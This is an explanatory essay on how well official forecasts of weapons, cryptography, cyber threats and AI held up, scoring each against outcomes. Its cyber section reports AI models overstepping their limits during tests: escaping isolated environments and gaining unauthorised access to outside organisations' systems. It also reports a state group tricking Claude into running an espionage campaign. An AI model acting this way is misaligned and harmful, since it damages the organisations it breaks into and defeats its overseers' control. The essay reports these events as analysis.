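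Assuming the worst is less risky with encryption than it was with missiles. Defenders of the missile-gap estimates also argued that it was the safer choice, but those estimates encouraged the United States to build weapons that the Soviet Union could see and respond to. Replacing encryption keys provokes nobody, and if the encryption will eventually be broken, the main cost of acting early is spending the money sooner.

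Moving too quickly is also risky, though, because the replacement may be less secure than the original. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering as a standard, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. A panel of 21 cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs far more computing resources than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel advised continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that users can replace any one method quickly.

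The deadlines may also prove useful for a reason that had little to do with quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they moved their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, NSA had cited the discoveries when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their changeover immediately. It was especially concerned about the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because changing them may require replacing the hardware.

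## How well have governments forecast cyber capabilities?

American officials have warned since the 1990s of a cyber attack that would cripple the country, but none has happened. Their forecasts of frequent and costly attacks short of catastrophe have been much more accurate. Britain's cyber security agency has since forecast how AI would help attackers by specific dates. It was mostly right about the kind of help AI would give, but AI became able to carry out an attack largely on its own sooner than the agency expected.

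### A cyber Pearl Harbor

On 11 October 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, said the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He gave no date or probability. He wanted Congress to pass a cyber security bill that had stalled in the Senate that summer, so he had a reason to describe the danger vividly.

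Fourteen years without such an attack are strong evidence against an imminent danger but not against a small yearly risk, so they are weaker evidence against him than they seem. If the risk had been 20 per cent a year, the chance of no attack in that time would have been about 4 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 50 per cent.

In their annual threat assessment of March 2013, US intelligence agencies saw only a "remote chance" of a major cyberattack on American infrastructure in the next two years that would cause long and widespread disruption, such as a regional blackout. The forecast included a deadline, a likelihood and an example of the severity the agencies had in mind, and it was right. In 2015 the agencies forecast a steady run of low-to-moderate attacks whose damage would add up, rather than a "Cyber Armageddon".

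Events roughly matched this forecast, with one large exception. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The exception was NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world in June 2017. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, well above the low-to-moderate level forecast.

The agencies forecast the effects of cyberattacks better than they forecast who would carry them out. In 2019 they judged that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks, and they expected criminals to disrupt hospitals, banks and public services. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for nearly a week, about as long as the agencies had thought China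 could disrupt one.

### Ukraine in 2022

American agencies correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but their forecasts of Russian cyber operations were much vaguer. On 23 January 2022 the Department of Homeland Security told local authorities and infrastructure operators that Russia would consider a cyber attack on the United States if it thought the Western response to an invasion threatened its long-term security. Russia may have considered one and decided against it, so the forecast cannot be scored.

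Russia attacked Ukrainian networks, as expected. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut the remote link to some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Other malware wiped computers in Ukrainian government offices. But the power stayed on in the first weeks, and an attempt to black out part of the grid in April failed. No destructive Russian attack on American infrastructure came to light.

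Many commentators had expected far worse Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine and concluded that Russia had underperformed. Lindy Cameron, who then ran Britain's cyber agency, disagreed, saying in September 2022 that Russia's cyber campaign was probably the most sustained and intensive on record. Both views are defensible, because Russia attacked often but Ukraine, which had been under attack for eight years and had help from Western companies, limited the damage.

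### Why the outcomes are hard to establish

Cyber forecasts are harder to check than missile forecasts because cyber operations leave much less visible evidence. Victims often keep quiet, and a government that finds foreign hackers in its networks may keep the discovery secret so it can watch them. Breaking into a network is also different from damaging it. Since 2023, American agencies have reported that a Chinese group broke into the networks of American infrastructure operators, apparently so it could disrupt their operations in a crisis. If so, the warnings described a real capability that the group has not used.

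Severity is just as hard to judge. Panetta spoke of an attack that would cause deaths. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that delays from a ransomware attack the year before had contributed to a patient's death, but that attack was very different from the one he had in mind.

Defences also affect whether a forecast turns out to be right. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Britain and EU states blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity. A forecast that a cyberattack would cause a blackout in Europe that year would have been wrong, even though a forecast of a serious attack on a European grid would have been right. The attackers may have done much the same thing whether or not the power went out.

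### The British forecast to 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its forecasts use a fixed scale of likelihood, much like the one Sherman Kent wanted. "Almost certain" means 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35, and "remote chance" 5 or less.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. It looked two years ahead. The main event for judging its accuracy came in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's Claude model into trying to break into about thirty companies and government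 agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

In the tables below, "late" means that the forecasters expected something to happen later than it did.

| Judgement in January 2024 | Stated likelihood | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Right, on thin evidence | Officials reported it within the year, but no count isolates AI's share |
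| The threat to 2025 will come from improving existing techniques | None given | Right | The 2025 campaign followed the usual stages of an intrusion, much faster |
| More advanced uses of AI will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Right | The first large case came in September 2025 |
| Only attackers with good training data, expertise and money will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely | Right on expertise, late on data | A state-backed group did it with a commercial model |
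| AI will give little help in moving through a network after breaking in | "Minimal uplift" | Late | In 2025 the AI collected passwords and used them to get further access |

The NCSC wrongly expected that attackers would need good data to train AI for cyber operations, and that this would limit advanced uses to a few rich states. The group in 2025 instead took a model that Anthropic had already trained to write software and connected it to ordinary security tools. The NCSC had said there was a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less "over time" as better models spread, but it gave no date.

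In its forecast, the NCSC assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative" AI, which it illustrated with systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. No such system had appeared by September 2025, so the forecast's errors cannot be blamed on that assumption failing. Instead, models became able to work through a long series of steps with little supervision.

The NCSC also named a sign by which to judge its forecast, which few official forecasters do. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This is a poor indicator, because the number of serious incidents depends on many things besides AI, including luck. The NCSC's annual reviews count 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the next year and 80 in the year after that. If the Centre counted in the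 same way each time, attackers would seem to have become much better at using AI in 2025 and then much worse, which is implausible. NCSC (2024) did state that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but this is the forecaster's own assessment, not an independent one.

### The forecast to 2027

The second forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. It does not specify whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year, which now matters for judging its accuracy.

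| Judgement in May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Verdict by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's most significant effect will come from finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely | Right | AI has helped to find flaws in very large numbers |
| AI will raise the frequency and intensity of cyber threats | Almost certain | Undecided | Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discovered flaws |
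| AI will shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use, already down to days | Almost certain | Undecided | The NCSC now advises patching within hours, but advice is not a measurement |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Right so far | Many organisations still lack basic protections |
| Technical surprise | Likely | Right | Models did things in 2026 that British testers had not seen before |
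| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Late on capability, undecided on use | See below |

The forecast about flaws was the best of them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. A British government pilot used AI to search the government's own networks and found hundreds of possible problems. In October 2026 AI helped to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The NCSC had also forecast that attackers would exploit flaws, but so far the evidence is mostly of people finding and fixing them.

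Some of the confident judgements were easy to get right. Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and one of those five is that poor security gives attackers more opportunity. Smith thought easy judgements like this would inflate an average.

The harder forecast was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Four months later, the group that used Claude had reduced the human role to a handful of decisions. The forecast held, but only narrowly. Anthropic noted that the model sometimes made up passwords or reported public information as secret, which was still an obstacle to full automation.

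Then, in the summer of 2026, models broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them online. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case, which Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

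Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

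These incidents count against the claim that people would need to stay involved, since nobody was directing the models when they broke in. They are weaker evidence about "advanced" attacks, because whether the break-ins were advanced depends on how well the organisations had protected themselves. The developers had also switched off the safeguards that released models have.

A test that AISI ran later in the year bears more directly on the forecast. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) describes the test, in which models had to attack a simulated company network from start to finish. The network took five months to build, with the NCSC's help, and contained no deliberately planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end,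 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had already warned in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra.

The simulated network had no security staff to notice the attack, no cloud systems and no real users, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, two models carried out a complex attack from beginning to end without a skilled person, less than nineteen months after the NCSC judged that skilled people would still be needed.

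Whether the forecast failed therefore depends on whether it was about what AI could do or what attackers would do with it. If it was about capability, its date was too late, at least for networks that nobody is guarding. If it was about real attacks by hostile groups, it has not yet been proved wrong, and the forecast period ends in either a few weeks or about a year. "Unlikely" means about 30 per cent, so the Brier score will be 0.09 if no such attack happens in that period and 0.49 if one does. An organisation deciding how fast to patch its computers would have cared more about the forecast of capability.

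### A newer forecast, to 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC replaced its forecast with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. It expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand what they already do, and not to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems (O'Sullivan, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). It judges it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (The Next Web, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*, 2026). It also thinks it highly likely that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by then.

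The last of these forecasts will be hard to score. Criminals already attack hospitals and their suppliers with ransomware, so the result depends on what counts as "AI-powered" malware. If the term covers malware partly written with a chatbot, the forecast may already be true, though victims would rarely be able to tell. If the malware has to contain or call a model while it spreads, the forecast is a much stronger claim.

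The careful wording was not always kept. The ABC News headline was that Britain "will face" AI attacks on its infrastructure by 2028, though the article has "will likely". Horne himself spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, a phrase that is not on the NCSC's scale and that Kent would have banned along with "serious possibility".

Within a month the NCSC was revising its advice. After the AISI result, it advised organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That would include its own forecast of May 2025. The forecast of November 2026 may also soon be out of date. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and two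 later models exceeded both trends.

The NCSC's December advice also forecasts that during 2027, comparable abilities will likely reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI could test this clearly by running such models on the same simulated network and seeing whether one succeeds by the end of 2027. "Likely" seems cautious, since AISI's work suggests that open models trail the best ones by four to six months. At that pace, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about spring 2027.

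## How have official forecasts of artificial intelligence fared?

Official bodies that doubted early progress in artificial intelligence (AI) were largely right for decades. Since 2016, AI has mostly gained abilities sooner than official forecasts predicted, and some forecasts went out of date within months. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and growth are harder to fault, partly because the economy has changed much less than the technology.

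### Two early verdicts

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed a decade of government-funded research on machine translation. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The government then cut most of the funding.

Whether the committee was right depends on what counts as useful. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program called Systran to make rough translations from Russian. But *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council, said that automatic translation had become usable only "in the last several years". By that standard, the committee's pessimism was justified for more than forty years.

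In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded science. He thought methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. He noted that the best chess programs played only as well as a good club amateur, and he saw little future in general-purpose robots. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody has yet built a robot that can do most of what a person can.

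Both verdicts led governments to cut research, and those cuts may have helped make the verdicts come true.

### What Japan's panels thought worth asking

Japan's Delphi surveys record how much attention experts paid to AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), of NISTEP, searched the survey database for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 122 topics.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
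|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The only AI topic in the 2005 survey was a chip that would understand emotions. Respondents scored its importance at 49, down from 64 in 1997 and 59 in 2001. The 2010 survey had no AI topics. Within two years, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had transformed image recognition. On a standard test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 per cent.

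Panels choose their topics a few years before a survey comes out, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa trace the two peaks to booms in AI research that began around 1980 and 2010. The panels' interest therefore followed enthusiasm in the field, and was lowest just before the largest advance. The counts are rough, because a word search misses topics that describe AI without naming it. Still, AI's share of all topics rose from about 1 per cent in 1992 to 5 per cent in 2025, when the list included a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists.

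### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic type of logic problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code. But it is still unreliable in places, and no system matches people across the full range of mental work.

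### The White House in 2016

In October 2016, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote in the covering letter to a White House report on artificial intelligence that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly in the next 20 years. The committee behind the report agreed with what it called the consensus of private experts that general AI was "at least decades" away. Obama spoke of "three decades, five decades" in an interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

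The forecast runs to 2036, so nobody can score it yet, but early signs suggest it will be wrong. Officials had asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was approaching, and the researchers named three kinds. One was success at broader tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was a single method that could do what had previously required several. The third was transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Language models had done the second and third by 2023, but the housecleaning robot does not yet exist. In June 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science wrote in *AI Scenarios 2030* that general AI could come before 2030 if existing methods kept improving fast enough, or well after 2030 if they did not.

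The American officials were cautious because earlier AI forecasts had been too optimistic. They cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it took 40. They also cited a review of 95 AI forecasts, most of which had put general AI about 20 years away whenever they were made. Caution was reasonable, but "very unlikely" was too strong for the evidence they had. In a survey that they quoted, half the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely by 2036.

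Suppose "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent, and a forecaster guided by the survey had said 40 per cent. If general AI arrives by 2036, the Brier scores will be 0.81 for the officials and 0.36 for the other forecaster. If it does not, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.16.

The officials' policy advice depended little on the forecast, because they thought the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superhuman AI were justified. They recommended that the government track milestones in AI and warned that this would become harder if competition made companies secretive. The warning proved correct, and by 2023 British officials were listing the lack of openness about training data among the obstacles to monitoring AI.

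### *Global Trends 2040*

The National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, also publishes a long-range outlook every four years. *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, says it does not aim to offer a specific prediction. It projects that AI will benefit "almost every aspect of life" by 2040, citing healthcare, transport, education, everyday software and crop yields as examples. It says general AI "may" come but gives no date.

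Little of this forecast can be proved wrong. The council was right that synthetic media would become a problem and that new technologies were taking less time to develop. But its examples for 2040 did not include AI that does scientific research or proves theorems, both of which arrived within six years. The long horizon may have added to the problem, because readers in 2021 could not tell which developments to expect by 2026 and which by 2040.

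### Britain's papers of 2023

In October 2023, just before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published two papers on the future of AI. One of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covered about 18 months and used a fixed scale of likelihood, so its forecasts are among the easiest to score.

| Event by 2025 | Stated likelihood | What happened |
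|---|---|---|
| Technical progress slows | Unlikely | It did not slow; models trained to reason step by step arrived in 2024 |
| Companies release larger, better language models | Almost certain | They did |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | They did not, though a Chinese one came close in January 2025 |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | It did not, though people had only a small part in one campaign later in 2025 |

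Using the midpoint of each range on the scale gives the four forecasts an average Brier score of about 0.05, which is very good, although two of them were fairly easy. The officials also wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which is probably true of any 18-month period and doesn't help anyone prepare.

The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, is harder to score because its five scenarios for 2030 were explicitly not predictions and had no probabilities attached. A fair test is whether the scenarios covered what happened and when it happened.

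The officials wrote that the agents of 2023 tended to get stuck in loops. In their scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI", a breakthrough in the late 2020s produces agents that can plan and complete complex tasks, and that sometimes hijack computers to reach their goals. Agents of roughly this kind existed by 2026, and the incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests resemble the hijackings in the scenario. But the officials were wrong about who would develop the agents. They imagined volunteers combining open-source tools, while the models that broke into those systems came from large companies.

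The scenario at the other extreme, "AI disappoints", has AI in 2030 still struggling with complex reasoning and usually needing close human oversight. AI had passed that point by 2026, so one of the five scenarios was obsolete after three years. The government did not publish the full set until April 2025.

Officials replaced the scenarios in June 2026 and renamed the most pessimistic one "Slow Burn", explaining that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". Even in this scenario, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days, but has trouble producing novel insights. AI was already close to this level in software by December 2026, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis four months after the scenarios were published challenged the forecast about novel insights.

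The new document also contains a figure that should have made officials more cautious about the pace of progress. The length of software task that the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere, the document gives a doubling time of about seven months, a rate at which models would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, because it comes from well-defined programming tasks and few of the test tasks are that long. But it would have to be about 18 times too high to match the seven-month rate.

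### The international reports

About 100 experts wrote the *International AI safety report*, which the British government published in January 2025. They found that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. This honestly reflected their disagreement, but no outcome could have contradicted it. The report was already out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had announced much better results in programming and abstract reasoning after the experts finished writing. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them.

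The second edition followed in February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The British scenarios published four months later put the figure at 12 hours. Most of the difference comes from the success rate required, because the 12-hour figure describes tasks that agents complete about half the time. A forecast of when AI will do "a day's work" therefore means little unless it includes a success rate.

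### China's models and chips

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. The United States changed those trends in October 2022 by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, so China's failure to take the lead by 2031 would not show that the panel was wrong.

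The panel's chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later became more confident. In May 2024 he put the United States two or three years ahead of China. Eight months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. British officials now think this ended America's uncontested lead, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. In March 2025 the intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement covers China's aims but not its chances of success.

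Officials have also underestimated China's ability to make advanced chips. The 2022 restrictions were meant to keep China from making advanced processors, but in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a Chinese-made seven-nanometre chip, which was more advanced than the restrictions were supposed to allow. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress there was no evidence China could make such chips "at scale", but Huawei went on to sell millions of phones that used them.

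In June 2025 another Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that autumn put its output of one model alone at about 300,000. Kessler may have been right about what Chinese factories could make, because Huawei had also obtained a large stock of parts made in Taiwan. If so, he overlooked a second source of material, as American analysts had with China's first atomic bomb.

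### Jobs and growth

In 2016 White House economists expected automation to hurt lower-wage workers most. They estimated that 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure, against 4 per cent of those paying over $40. In the White House's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), officials thought that AI could not yet replace human creativity and judgement, according to TOP500's *White House Frames AI Policy Technology Is Not Destiny*.

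The pattern now looks closer to the reverse. According to the Government Office for Science, 99 per cent of current AI use is for mental work done on computers, and about 70 per cent of British jobs involve tasks that AI could do or help with. Such exposure does not necessarily lead to job loss. Hiring has slowed more for entry-level and more exposed jobs than for others, but there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause. The economists were probably wrong about which jobs AI would reach first, but it is too early to tell who will lose most.

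The size of AI's economic effect is also uncertain. By October 2025 about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, yet only around one British firm in four uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. Studies have found productivity gains of up to 56 per cent on particular tasks, but it is unclear how much of this reaches whole firms or the economy. The evidence so far does not rule out the National Intelligence Council's estimate, reported in Global Village Space's *The US' predictions for 2040 are alarming*, that automation could eliminate 9 per cent of jobs and greatly change a third over 15 to 20 years.

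### Did private forecasters do better?

Most academic experts' forecasts were as late as the officials'. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The typical answer was around 2050 for winning a leading American mathematics competition for students, and around 2060 for routinely proving theorems fit for the best journals. By 2026, AI could do the first and had proved far harder theorems than most journals publish. When the group repeated its survey in 2023, the median date for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than a year before.

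A few outsiders quickly recognized that the White House report underestimated AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, published a month later, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew they were underestimating AI and did not want to alarm the public.

Staff at the leading laboratories did better than either group. In 2023 several of them told British officials that some form of general AI was possible within five to ten years, while surveys of experts gave median dates between 2040 and 2068. The officials reported both views but cautioned that many people who claimed general AI was near had a commercial interest in it. The warning was sensible, since insiders can be badly wrong, as Simon's chess prediction shows. But the laboratory staff had also seen the next models before anyone else, and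 the officials could not tell how much the staff's forecasts reflected that knowledge and how much they reflected commercial interest.

Insiders have been less reliable about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered more training places for radiologists than ever.

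## Why do the errors repeat, and why are breakthroughs missed?

Official forecasts have put the arrival of new technologies both too early and too late. The table gives the timing errors of twelve forecasts, rounded to whole years, with a minus sign where the technology came sooner than forecast. The errors are approximate because some of the forecast dates were deadlines or earliest dates rather than best guesses.

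| Technology | Forecast made | Date forecast | Actual date | Timing error (years) | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | −4 | 5 |
| Soviet thermonuclear test | March 1953 | Mid-1955 | August 1953 | −2 | 2 |
| Soviet ICBM | March 1957 | 1960 or 1961 | 1961 | 0 to +1 | 3 to 4 |
| Soviet ICBM | December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | 1961 | +2 to +3 | 1 to 2 |
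| Chinese atomic bomb | August 1964 | Mid-1965 at the earliest | October 1964 | −1 or more | 1 |
| New Soviet heavy bomber | 1972 | 1978 | 1988 | +10 | 6 |
| Human genome sequence | 1990 | 2005 | 2003 | −2 | 15 |
| Cloned livestock | By early 1997 | 2015 | 1997 | −18 | 18 |
| North Korean ICBM | 1999 | 2015 | 2017 | +2 | 16 |
| Iranian ICBM | 1999 | 2015 | None by February 2026 | More than +10 | 16 |
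| Chinese stealth fighter | 2009 | After 2020 | 2017 | −3 or more | 11 or more |
| Exascale computer | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 | +4 | 8 |

Six of the technologies came sooner than forecast, and the errors do not grow steadily with the length of the forecast. The fifteen-year forecast for the genome was off by two years, and the two-year forecast for the Soviet thermonuclear test was off by most of that time. The Soviet test shocked the United States because it came only nine months after the first American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

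The large errors come at turning points, when a country or laboratory does something for the first time or a programme stalls. The March 1957 forecast of a Soviet ICBM was nearly right, but the one made nine months later, just after Sputnik, was not. The agencies also kept forecasting a new Soviet heavy bomber and, as Garthoff records, kept postponing the expected date. These are well-known cases, so they cannot show how large a typical error is.

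### Blame and budgets

Fear of underestimating an enemy can push a forecast far above the analyst's best guess. Suppose an analyst gets nine units of blame for each missile by which the forecast is too low and one unit for each missile by which it is too high. Raising the forecast by one missile then avoids nine units of blame if the true number is higher and adds one if it is not. This lowers the expected blame as long as the chance of a higher number is more than one in ten. An analyst who wants to avoid blame will therefore report a number that has only a 10 per cent chance of being too low.

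This mechanism should lead forecasters to overestimate hostile weapons, especially after a surprise. Team B, the outside panel that challenged the CIA's estimates in 1976, fits this pattern. It forecast 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. But the CIA had chosen the panel for its sceptical views, so its members may simply have believed the worst. The five forecasts of Soviet ICBMs from 1963 to 1967 were all too low, which counts against the mechanism. The agencies had recently been wrong about a missile gap, so an overestimate may have seemed the more embarrassing mistake.

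Budgets push in the same direction when the agency that makes the forecast also buys the weapons that would counter the threat. If so, the agencies with the most to gain should give the highest estimates, as the Air Force did for Soviet missiles. Another test came in January 1960, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, ordered a new study, in which each American service supplied figures for its Soviet counterpart, and the total was even higher. When the CIA asked the services to justify their claims in detail, in many cases they could not. In May the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". Self-interest may not be the whole explanation, since the Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft, not people.

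Overestimates can also arise when nobody exaggerates. From 1974 to 1986 the agencies forecast every year that the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces faster than it did. Each programme looked plausible alone, but all of them together would have required a huge increase in spending. If ten independent programmes each have a 70 per cent chance of arriving on schedule, the most likely number to do so is seven, and the chance that all ten do is under 3 per cent. But a forecaster who lists each programme at its most likely date will show all ten arriving on schedule.

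### Assuming that a rival would do as you would

Mirror-imaging can make forecasts too high or too low, depending on how the rival's situation differs from the analyst's own. It led American analysts to expect more Soviet tanker aircraft and fewer medium bombers than the Soviets built.

The Soviet bomb may look like another example. Steury (2005) argues in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that analysts forced their scraps of evidence into a timetable based on the American bomb project, which made no allowance for Soviet spies, information published after the war, captured German scientists or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

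The American timetable was a better guide than this suggests. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just matched the small reactor that the United States started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting theirs, and adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb 32 months later. The analysts were therefore about six months out on the starting date and one month out on the pace. Most of the error in the 1953 forecast came from the extra years they allowed because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

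### Consensus, habit and fashion

Forecasters who expect the present to continue will recognize turning points late. On 1 December 1988 the American agencies wrote that they had not detected changes clearly showing that new security ideas or resource limits were taking hold under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. They still expected 80 to 120 new Blackjack heavy bombers by the late 1990s. Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In August 1991 the agencies reduced the Blackjack forecast to about 40 by 2000, and the Soviet Union broke up that December.

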